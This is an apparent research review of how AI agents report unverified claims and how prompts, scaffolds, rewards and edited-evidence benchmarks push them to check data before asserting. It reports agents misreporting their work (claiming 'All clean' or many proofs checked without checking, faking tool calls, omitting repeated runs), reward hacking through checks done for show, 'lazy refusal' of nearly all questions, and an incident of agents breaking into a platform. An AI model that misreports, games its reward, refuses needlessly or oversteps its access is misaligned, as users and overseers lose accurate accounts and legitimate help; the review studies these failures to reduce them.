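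| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| The original message and the board itself | 30.1% | 64.8% |

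People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description of what the AI had done helped a lot, even though it contained no hedging. This supports stating the evidence in a report on chg, since a user who reads "−10.0 expected, 8.0 found" can judge the conclusion without relying on the model's confidence.

Hedges helped further when the researchers placed them on wrong moves, which they could do only because they knew the answers. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the placement, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong moves, barely more than the 64% expected from random placement. People then accepted fewer correct moves than with the description alone, although this could be due to chance. The participants were judging recordings, and people might behave differently in a live game.

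In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words highlighted. None of these displays reliably made people more accurate. Highlighting words made people agree with the chatbot more often. Scoring each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, which suggests that people can rely on a display of uncertainty instead of doing the checking it is supposed to encourage.

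*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 5,151 people that confidence and source labels had small effects on how people rated a chatbot's answers. The effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence label means. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had "double-checked", so she wouldn't need to. Even a well-calibrated model that reports high confidence in a guess can therefore lead users to think it checked the answer when it didn't.

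### The objection to constant hedging

One objection to flags is that they give the reader no information if a model flags everything. Suppose a model describes 20 columns and gets five wrong. If it flags all 20, each description still has a 25% chance of being wrong, the same as without flags. A user with time to check six columns would find 1.5 errors on average. If the model instead flags only six descriptions, including four of the wrong ones, the user can check those six and find four errors. Only one of the 14 unflagged descriptions is wrong.

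Stated confidence can be just as uninformative. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a narrow test in which six models tried to identify the answer a teenager had written. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and rarely differed much from that, so it was almost no help in judging any one answer. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation was just 0.12.

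Hedging may also make a model less popular. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who thought the AI was more confident also tended to be more satisfied with it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a company would be tempted to remove flags, including useful ones.

Flags could vary with the evidence, but the puzzle experiment shows why this is difficult if the model has to rely on its own sense of uncertainty. The model can report whether it compared chg with the revenue column without judging its own confidence, because the trace records its checks. A flag such as "I checked chg against revenue and took the other headings at face value" is short and shows the user where a mistake could be. None of these experiments tested such flags, so it isn't clear how well readers would use them. They would also be less useful in a file where most of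 the unchecked headings are obvious, like "Month".

A hedge should also cover only the part of a claim that is in doubt. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a pop-up hint in seven places but had missed one. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent did. It would be better for the agent to say that it added the hint in six places and to name the one it missed.

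### Linking each claim to its result

Anthropic's suggested instructions already tell some agents to claim a check only if a tool result supports it. Yang and colleagues propose that a report should also carry that evidence. Each claim would name the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of the test, the record that supports it, and anything still unverified. A scaffold could do this for chg as follows:

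1. The software numbers every tool result and stores it where the agent can't edit it.
2. The model attaches the number of a result to each check it claims to have made.
3. A program rejects the claim if no such result exists, or if the file has changed since.
4. The user sees the result beside the claim, in this case the calculated changes next to the column's 8.0, 10.0 and 10.0.

The last step matters because, in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, people often ignored clickable sources but engaged more with evidence that appeared within the answer.

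Claude Sonnet 5 would have struggled to link its claim about 240 proofs to any evidence, since it had opened only one. In a case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied", and reported "All clean". That line shows that the program ran, but it can also appear when the program has found errors. Showing the result would have exposed the agent's mistake.

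However, a link can't show that the check was good. A model could link its claim about chg to a real calculation that shows only that the values are plausible percentages, or to one with a bug.

A link also doesn't show that the model took in what it read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model could have linked to the correct file and still made this false claim about its contents.

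Pointers can also be wrong. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked ten code fixes that an agent on their own platform had announced as successful. Eight announcements gave enough detail to look up the fix, and four of those eight failed the check at the stated location. This is only weak evidence that the agent invented fixes, because the code turned up somewhere in all four cases and Lei and Lei couldn't reproduce the reason for one of the failures. But a person following the agent's directions could have ended up in the wrong file.

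Links also depend on the trace being accurate. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The software, rather than the agent, therefore has to keep the record.

Finally, links cover only the claims a model makes, not what it leaves out. Fable 5 could have linked its best score to a real training run without mentioning the repeats. Users would have to read the rest of the trace to find such an omission, and few will do that.

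A second model could do much of that reading. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trace, guided by the patterns they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their random sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. They measured these rates against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share some of the detector's errors. The detector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, which the command normally does, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

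## Training models to check before they assert

Prompts and scaffolds work on a finished model. Developers can also train the model to check, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model therefore learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developer intended.

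### When does a guess pay?

Scoring that never penalizes wrong answers encourages guessing. OpenAI's paper *Why language models hallucinate* found this kind of scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because the model still isn't penalized for guessing when its search fails.

Now suppose a right answer still earns one point, but a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

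$$p \times 1 - (1-p)L = p(1+L) - L$$

points from answering and 0 from abstaining. Answering therefore pays only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. A model that gives its best reading of chg a probability of 0.6 should assert it if the penalty is 1 and abstain if the penalty is 3.

OpenAI's researchers propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and giving the corresponding penalty for a wrong answer. (Their text pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) If the instructions don't state the penalty, no single model can do best in general, because higher penalties favor more cautious models. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, and testers can vary the threshold to see whether it does.

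Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does. The researchers consider this impractical because the harm depends on the task and the user. The developer of a data analysis tool has fewer kinds of tasks and users to consider, and could probably estimate the harm reasonably well.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A threshold settles only whether to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model also state its confidence, $q$, in each answer. Write $c$ for correctness, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

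$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to score forecasts. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals its probability of being right $p$, which gives a score of $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chances. If a guess is right 60% of the time, a model that states 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, and one that claims certainty scores 0.20.

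Some other ways of scoring confidence would backfire. The logarithmic score, also popular with forecasters, has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If it replaced the Brier score here, a model that stated 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average. It would earn exactly 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

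Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and often left out one or both paragraphs. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration gap | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration gap |
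|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The ordinary reward made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions. The new reward more than halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on those questions, with no real loss of accuracy. The remaining gap still averaged 21 points, which is large for a user who relies on the model's confidence.

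Agents are harder to calibrate because they take many steps. Suppose an agent takes two steps and is rightly 80% confident in each. Both will be right between 60% and 80% of the time, depending on how often its mistakes occur together. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point in general in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and they also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

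Neither the penalty nor the calibration reward depends on whether the model checked any data. A model that hasn't opened the file and honestly reports 60% confidence gets the same expected score as any other model with a 60% chance of being right. These incentives encourage checking only indirectly, because a check that makes the model more likely to be right also raises its expected score.

### Rewarding a look at the evidence

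In an invented example, a model's guesses are right 80% of the time and its checked answers 95% of the time. Checking lowers the reward by 0.2, perhaps because the developer penalizes each tool call. The table shows the average reward under five scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Guess | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 1 for errors | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Honest confidence (the Brier rule) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
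| Half credit for unchecked right answers | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Half credit and a penalty of 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Suppose a model's guesses are right 80% of the time, its checked answers are right 95% of the time, and each check deducts 0.2 points. If correct answers earn one point and wrong answers earn nothing, training favors guessing, because a guess earns 0.80 on average and a checked answer earns 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. If correct guesses earn only half a point and wrong answers lose a point, training favors checking, because a guess earns 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.20 and a checked answer earns 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.70.

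Any of the changes is enough to favor checking here, but they give different results when guesses are more accurate. If guesses were right 94% of the time, a penalty alone would favor guessing, which would score 0.88 against 0.70 for checking. Half credit and a penalty together would still favor checking, with guessing down to 0.41, although checking would hardly improve accuracy. Checking would be wasteful for a heading like "Month", but it might be reasonable for figures in an audit, where people want to know that somebody checked them.

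Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, used a reward of this kind to train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They worried that agents might believe a claim because many pages repeat it. To test this, they added paraphrased copies of a false claim, which they call echoes, and left the original source of the right answer in place. Eight echoes overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that various agents had got right.

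The agents' main problem was that they didn't find the source. The echoes filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching. Three agents that the researchers examined closely gave in to eight echoes 25% to 34% of the time when they had retrieved the source, about as often as to a single echo. When they hadn't retrieved it, they gave in 70% to 85% of the time.

EchoSpec scores each attempt as follows:

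| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, source retrieved | 1 |
| Abstained, and the researchers had deleted the source | 1 |
| Right answer, source not retrieved | 0.25 |
| Abstained, but the question had an answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.10 |

The agent also receives a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the source and the articles that lead to it, regardless of its answer.

The penalty is surprisingly mild. By the formula above, an agent that has the source should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Without the source, a right answer earns only 0.25, so the threshold rises to 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. Most users would want much more confidence than that, but a higher penalty made agents less useful. In simpler training runs, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention from 31% to 45% when the source was missing, and lowered accuracy on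 the unaltered collection from 24.7% to 20.9%.

### How well EchoSpec worked

A reward can only reinforce behavior that a model sometimes shows, and the untrained agents rarely searched past the first articles that echoed the source. Yang, Zeng and Li therefore used imitation before reinforcement learning. They gave a larger model a note listing the articles that led to the source and collected its successful searches. They then removed the note and trained the small model to imitate those searches.

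These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures are for collections with eight false echoes, and the last is for collections without the source.

| Training | Gave in to the echoes | Found the source | Answered correctly | Abstained when the source was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
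| Penalty for errors, no imitation | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| Imitation only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |

With EchoSpec, the model gave in half as often and found the source more than three times as often, though still only about a quarter of the time. Its abstentions are less impressive than they look, because it also abstained on 27.8% of questions when the source was available. On ordinary questions, it answered fewer correctly than the model trained only on right answers (34.9% against 36.5%), but a larger share of its answers were right (47.1% against 37.2%).

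The reduced credit for unsupported answers seems to have contributed little. When Yang, Zeng and Li gave full credit instead, the model accepted 31.1% of the false claims, compared with 32.4% in the matching run with reduced credit. The only clear difference came when they added eight echoes of a *true* claim. The model then found the source 26.3% of the time with full credit and 31.3% with reduced credit. One would expect reduced credit to matter here, since an agent that copies a true echo is right without having checked anything. However, the comparison includes only one run with full credit.

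The trained model also did worse on unfamiliar wording. It accepted 19.0% of the false claims written by the model that wrote the training echoes, and 38.8% of those written by a different model.

### Rewarding a refusal

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, also trained search agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, but focused on how to reward abstaining. They first tried fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. An agent trained this way from scratch refused 99.9% of the questions, because refusing always earned a small reward without any effort, while searching took several steps and often failed. The researchers call this "lazy refusal".

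The EchoSpec paper suggests an explanation for why so small a reward had such a large effect. GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt each question several times. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels out the size of the difference between their rewards. If four of six attempts give wrong answers and two abstain, each abstention counts as +1.41 and each wrong answer as −0.71, whether the original difference was 0.05 points or 5.

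When Yang, Zeng and Li used the standard version of GRPO, their agent began abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. They therefore left out the division. Zhang and colleagues kept it, which is probably part of why 0.05 was enough to ruin their agent.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was also unreliable. When they made up 30% of the data, an agent trained from scratch refused 52% of the test questions, while one that had first imitated a stronger model's searches refused fewer than 2%.

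The method that Zhang and colleagues settled on, AWA-RL, ties the reward for refusing to the difficulty of the question. Before training, they measure how often an earlier version of the agent, one that never abstains, gets the question right. If that share is $p$, the basic reward for refusing is

$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. With $\gamma = 0.2$, refusing earns 0.37 on a question the earlier agent got right 10% of the time, and 0.13 on one it got right half the time. A lower $\gamma$ makes refusing less attractive. The system also adjusts the reward during training if the agent refuses more or less often than expected.

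The table shows averages over three question sets for agents that had first learned by imitation. Precision is the share of given answers that were right.

| Reward for refusing | Refused | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL gained about ten points of precision for about two points of accuracy, a much better trade than the fixed reward offered.

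The habit may not carry over well to other settings. Yang, Zeng and Li tested the released AWA-RL agent and found that it never abstained when they had deleted the source. Their test was rather strict, allowing four searches where the agent's developers had allowed 20 rounds of interaction. In 60% of the runs, the agent reached the limit and tried to search a fifth time. But it also refused only about 1% or fewer of the ordinary questions in their tests.

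AWA-RL could teach a model to refuse questions about an unexplained heading like chg, even when one calculation could answer them. If the earlier agent rarely opened files, it would often have been wrong about such headings, so training would give a high reward for refusing.

### Rewarding the choice itself

In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose among four responses: answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user, and saying they can't help. A model has similar options with chg. Each training example included the right choice, so the obvious method was to reward the model for making it.

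That method made the model confident in its mistakes. The researchers measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own response a lower probability. Before training, wrong choices tended to have higher perplexity than right ones, and the two distributions overlapped by 34.5%. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they overlapped by 70.2%, so perplexity was much less useful for telling wrong choices from right ones.

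Their method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for the choice by

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/0.1}},$$

where $m$ is the average perplexity of wrong responses minus that of right ones. If the two are equal, the multiplier is 0.5. If the wrong responses are higher by 0.2, it is 0.88. The model therefore earns most when it makes the right choice and finds the wrong ones improbable. This brought the overlap back down to 35.3%.

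The results below are for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on When2Call, a benchmark of such choices.

| Training | Accuracy | False direct answers | Unsupported tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 17.1% | 41.5% |
| Reward for the right choice | 72.5% | 24.8% | 5.7% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 5.1% | 17.8% |

The ordinary reward largely stopped the model from calling tools it shouldn't have, but the model also answered directly more often when it should have done something else. That is worse for a developer who wants models to check. TRUST reduced both kinds of error compared with the untrained model, though it led to about three times as many unsupported tool calls as the ordinary reward.

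TRUST also worked better than the ordinary reward on tasks the model hadn't been trained on. On ToolSandbox, a test of longer conversations with tools, the ordinary reward lowered the model's score from 52.9 to 39.4, while TRUST raised it to 56.4. On another broad benchmark, TRUST raised the overall score from 38.6 to 48.0, but the web search score fell from 6 to 3.

One part of TRUST's reward is poorly suited to training models to check. Before the multiplier, the right choice earns 3 points, a near miss earns 2 and any other choice earns 1. When the right choice is to call a tool, answering directly counts as a near miss, so a model that guessed what "chg" means when it should have run code would get two thirds of the credit. Anyone adapting TRUST to data analysis should probably give that mistake the lowest score.

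### Checks performed for show

If training rewards checks, a model may learn to produce whatever the grader counts as a check. It could print the first five rows of the sales table, or confirm that the chg column contains numbers, and then assert its original guess. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) as the common failure in this kind of training.

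*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent could exploit a reward for fixing its code and testing it again after a failure. The agent can rerun the same test several times without fixing anything, and the language model that judges the run may accept this as persistence. Zhang and colleagues anticipated a similar trick with citations. Their agent earned credit for citing the documents that supported its answer, so it could have cited every document it had retrieved.

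Both projects respond with penalties. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, programs search the trace for suspicious patterns, such as consecutive repeats of a command or commands that do nothing, and subtract a point from any step that contains one. They never add points, so the agent can't raise its score by satisfying them. Zhang and colleagues have their judge deduct points for irrelevant citations. These penalties are useful, but they catch only tricks that someone has thought of. An agent could evade a rule against repeated commands by changing each command slightly.

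A developer can also choose training data on which a check for show gains the model nothing. Suppose chg means a monthly change in half the training files and a yearly change in the other half, and the headings don't show which. A guess is right 50% of the time. With the other numbers from the invented case unchanged, even grading on plain accuracy gives a real check 0.75 and an unchecked guess 0.50. A check for show gets 0.30, because the model loses points for the tool call and is still guessing. The grader therefore wouldn't need to decide what counts as a check.

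EchoSpec relies on the same idea. Its true and false echoes have the same wording except for the answer, so the agent can't learn to recognize false ones by their style. Some training examples also use an edited source, which changes the right answer. An agent could still collect the bonus for retrieving the source and then ignore it, but the trained Qwen agent mostly didn't. When it had the source, it gave in to eight echoes only 6% of the time on one set of questions and 13% on the other.

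With made-up files, a developer could also test whether each check distinguishes between the two readings. A program could rerun the model's code on a copy of the file in which the other reading is true, and give credit only if the result changes. Code that just prints five rows would pass, because the numbers would differ, so the program would have to compare the conclusions that the two runs support. This comparison is easy when the code counts matching rows, but harder for most other output.

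The grader also needs a record of what the model did. *Autonomous Research Agents* argues that a reward should reflect what the agent executed, not a logged summary of it. If the grader read only the model's final report, training would reward the sentence "I compared all three rows" whether or not the model had compared them, which would teach the model to overclaim.

### Training or a better scaffold?

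Ríos-García and colleagues studied scientific agents and concluded that better scaffolds can't fix poor reasoning and that developers will have to train models to reason well. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But BlackSwan, the scaffold that makes an agent look for evidence against its own actions, beat the best competing method by about 15 points without changing the model.

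Both results can be right, because the share of variation a factor explains depends on which versions of it the researchers compared. Ríos-García and colleagues compared three models of very different ability but only two general-purpose scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. Neither scaffold makes the agent test its guesses. The 1.5% therefore shows that switching between those two scaffolds matters little, but not how much a scaffold that requires checks would help.

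BlackSwan's results also depend heavily on the model. Oh and colleagues found that an ordinary agent completed 12.2% of AppWorld's challenge tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B and 77.5% with GLM-5.3-Flash. Across the four models they tested with reasoning switched on, BlackSwan added between 6 and 26 points to the ordinary agent's score. With Qwen3-4B it reached 27.6%, still far below what the ordinary agent achieved with GLM-5.3-Flash. A scaffold also can't add much when the ordinary agent rarely fails. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the ordinary agent already completed 98.8%, and BlackSwan completed 99.5%.

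Even a change of format sometimes has a large effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 retail tasks with one standard scaffold and 6 with another. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, much of that difference could be luck.

Another experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues supports their conclusion better. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to help on tasks with a known procedure. On most of the harder tasks, including identifying molecules, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This isn't direct evidence against scaffolds like BlackSwan, though, because giving an agent the first steps of another run is different from making it test its own guess.

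For a developer, the choice between training and a scaffold depends partly on cost and control. A trained model needs no extra verification procedure when people use it, whereas BlackSwan can multiply the cost of a task by nine. But a scaffold can enforce a rule, such as withholding any description of a column until the trace contains a comparison with the data, while training only makes that comparison more likely. Many developers use commercial models that they can't retrain in this way, so they are limited to prompts and scaffolds.

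Developers can also use a scaffold to produce training examples. The note in EchoSpec's first stage was a temporary scaffold that helped a larger model find the source, and the smaller model then learned to search that way without the note. A developer could collect runs in which BlackSwan's agent raised a suspicion, tested it and corrected itself, and train a model to do the same unprompted. The quality of the examples would matter. When Yang, Zeng and Li had the 7B model produce its own examples, the trained agent gave in to eight echoes 51.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% when the examples came from the larger model.

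## Measuring whether answers follow the data

A developer who has trained a model to check its guesses can't tell whether it does just by counting how often it gets the meaning of unclear headings right. Suppose "chg" means the percentage change on the previous month in 19 of every 20 test files. A model that always gives that meaning without opening a file will score 95%.

Scientific benchmarks can have the same weakness. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested agents on BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about biology datasets. The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. A right answer on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned anything from the data.

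### Why a single run can't show it

One might hope to settle the matter by reading the trace. Zhang and Li argue that no evaluation of a single run can show that an answer came from the data, however detailed the record is:

1. Take any run, with its trace and its answer.
2. Imagine a second agent that does exactly the same things on this dataset, but would have given the same answer if the data had pointed elsewhere.
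3. An evaluator who sees only this run has identical information about both agents, and so must give them the same score.
4. Only one of the two agents was following the data, so the score can't show which kind of agent produced the run.

The second agent is plausible. The chemistry agent that kept its isopropyl ester hypothesis ran a good check and then explained the result away. If the check had happened to support its guess, its trace would have looked like careful work.

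The argument is sound, but it also applies to any fixed set of runs, since two agents could behave alike on ten datasets and differ on the eleventh. A trace with a good check is still some evidence that the agent used the data. Running the agent on edited data adds evidence by ruling out the most worrying possibility, that the agent would have given the same answer regardless of the data.

### Editing the evidence

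Zhang and Li ran each agent on the original data and on three kinds of edited version, with the same question and prompt each time:

- Evidence intact: they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers. The answer should stay the same.
- Evidence withdrawn: they removed what the answer depends on, for example by deleting a gene. The agent should change its answer or say that the data can't decide.
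- Evidence reversed: they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes. The agent should switch to that option.

To determine which answer each version of the data supported, the researchers chose a statistic for each question in advance. If the question is which gene marks a certain type of cell, the statistic is a gene's average activity in those cells minus its average in all the others. The researchers recalculated the statistic on every edited file and used the file only if the edit had worked as intended.

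An edited file can also contain traces of the edit. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored in the header of a compressed file. The researchers therefore passed every version, including the original, through the same program to remove such traces.

An answer is evidence-grounded if it changes, or the agent qualifies it, when someone changes or removes the data supporting it. Write $a$, $a_w$ and $a_r$ for the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, $k$ for the official answer, and $k'$ for the answer that the reversed data support. Evidence-grounded accuracy is then

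$$P\big(a = k \ \text{ and } \ (a_w \neq a \ \text{ or the agent says the data can't decide}) \ \text{ and } \ a_r = k'\big).$$

Under this formula, an agent can pass the withdrawal test by switching to any other answer, even a careless one. A stricter variant gives credit only if the agent says the data are insufficient to determine the answer.

### One question in every version

One question is which gene was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The official answer is PECAM1, and the original data support it. For the withdrawn version, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the files. For the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell.

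| Runs | Original and shuffled data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, but says the data can't decide | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| All other runs (11) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and the benchmark's scoring rule gave the answer full marks. All 16 runs were right on the original data, but only the three Haiku runs (19%) count as evidence-grounded.

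The two GPT-5.6-Terra runs are consistent with answering by elimination. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cells, so an agent can choose PECAM1 without measuring it. Elimination is reasonable in a multiple-choice test, but scientists seldom have four options that are certain to include the right one.

### Results across the questions

Here are the results for all 18 BAISBench questions in the study, as percentages. Each model attempted every version three times.

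| Model | Right with data | Right without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The three Claude models average 41% on the last measure. When the evidence was missing, they said in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the official answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%.

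Haiku 4.5 has the lowest accuracy in the table but the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead comes from unexplained changes to its answer after a withdrawal. Under the stricter variant, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it can't analyze the data, or because it already has an answer in mind. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten questions and their data with a meaningless code. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, which is close to chance. Their accuracy with the data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

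So the agents could analyze the data well enough, and the familiar names probably misled them. Posit's plotting tests support this, since models described plots much better when the columns had neutral names. Hiding the names helped less when the evidence was missing, because the agents could still rule out the other three options.

The sample is small. Of the 193 questions in this part of BAISBench, only 22 could be answered with a simple statistic. The researchers dropped four of those because the original data didn't support the official answer, and in one case the gene in that answer wasn't in the files. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for how often it followed reversed data runs from 39% to 80%. Every model shows the general pattern, but the differences between models could easily be due to chance.

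Other researchers have used edited evidence to test agents they trained themselves. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), the trained agent responded correctly to 92% of edits that only reworded the evidence, but to 69% of edits that changed its meaning. A test that used only rewording would have left out the harder edits, and a model that ignored the evidence completely could have passed it.

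*CARE-3D* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes. Its training gives more credit for evidence that makes the right answer more probable. When the researchers edited relevant evidence and changed the expected answers to match, the agent's accuracy fell 0.9 points. A model trained only to imitate examples lost 6.3 points. This suggests that developers can train models to follow evidence more closely, at least on tasks like these.

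### When the scoring rewards the wrong answer

If someone reverses a benchmark's data but the official answer stays the same, agents that follow the data will lose points. Zhang and Li measured how often a run that followed the reversed data outscored one that didn't. Ideally this would be close to 100%, and a scorer that didn't distinguish between the two would get 50%. The benchmark's own scoring rule got 11%.

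Claude Opus 5.5 got 12% when judging the whole trace, and GPT-5.6-Sol got 10%, though language models that judge this way could in principle do better. As on an ordinary benchmark, both had the official answer and didn't know about the edits. When told that matching the official answer wasn't enough, they got 83% and 73%. No human experts checked the judges' scores.

In one case, the researchers removed the samples of deep tooth decay that a question was about. Agents in three scaffolds reported that the samples were missing, then named the gene VCAM1 because of its known function. The Claude judge gave each 7 out of 10 under the ordinary instructions and 3 under the new ones.

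The answer format was also part of the problem. When given an extra option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never on the original data. The rate at which they were marked as giving the official answer without evidence fell from 77% to 31%. The extra option helped much less with reversed data, which do support an answer.

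Strict grading can also hide good behavior. On a synthetic genetics problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After the researchers swapped the two groups, its estimate became −1.87 and the true value −2.40. The model had followed the change in the data exactly, but both estimates were too far from the true values, so it scored zero, the same score as an agent that ignored the swap.

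### Prior knowledge as evidence

Biologists have good reason to regard PECAM1 as a marker of endothelial cells, so one could object that an agent that knows this should trust it over a single odd file. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent's knowledge makes PECAM1 10,000 times as likely as PAX7 to be the right marker, and that one file in 1,000 has swapped labels. Seeing the reversed file then cuts the odds by a factor of about 1,000, which still leaves them at about 10 to 1 for PECAM1. Also, the question is which gene was *used* to identify the cells, and editing a file can't change that.

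Zhang and Li reply that their measure "does not penalise prior knowledge". An agent that knows all about PECAM1 can still get full credit if its answer responds to the data it is given. They also doubt that the agents were behaving like cautious scientists. In most runs where the agent kept the official answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often than other reversals (67%).

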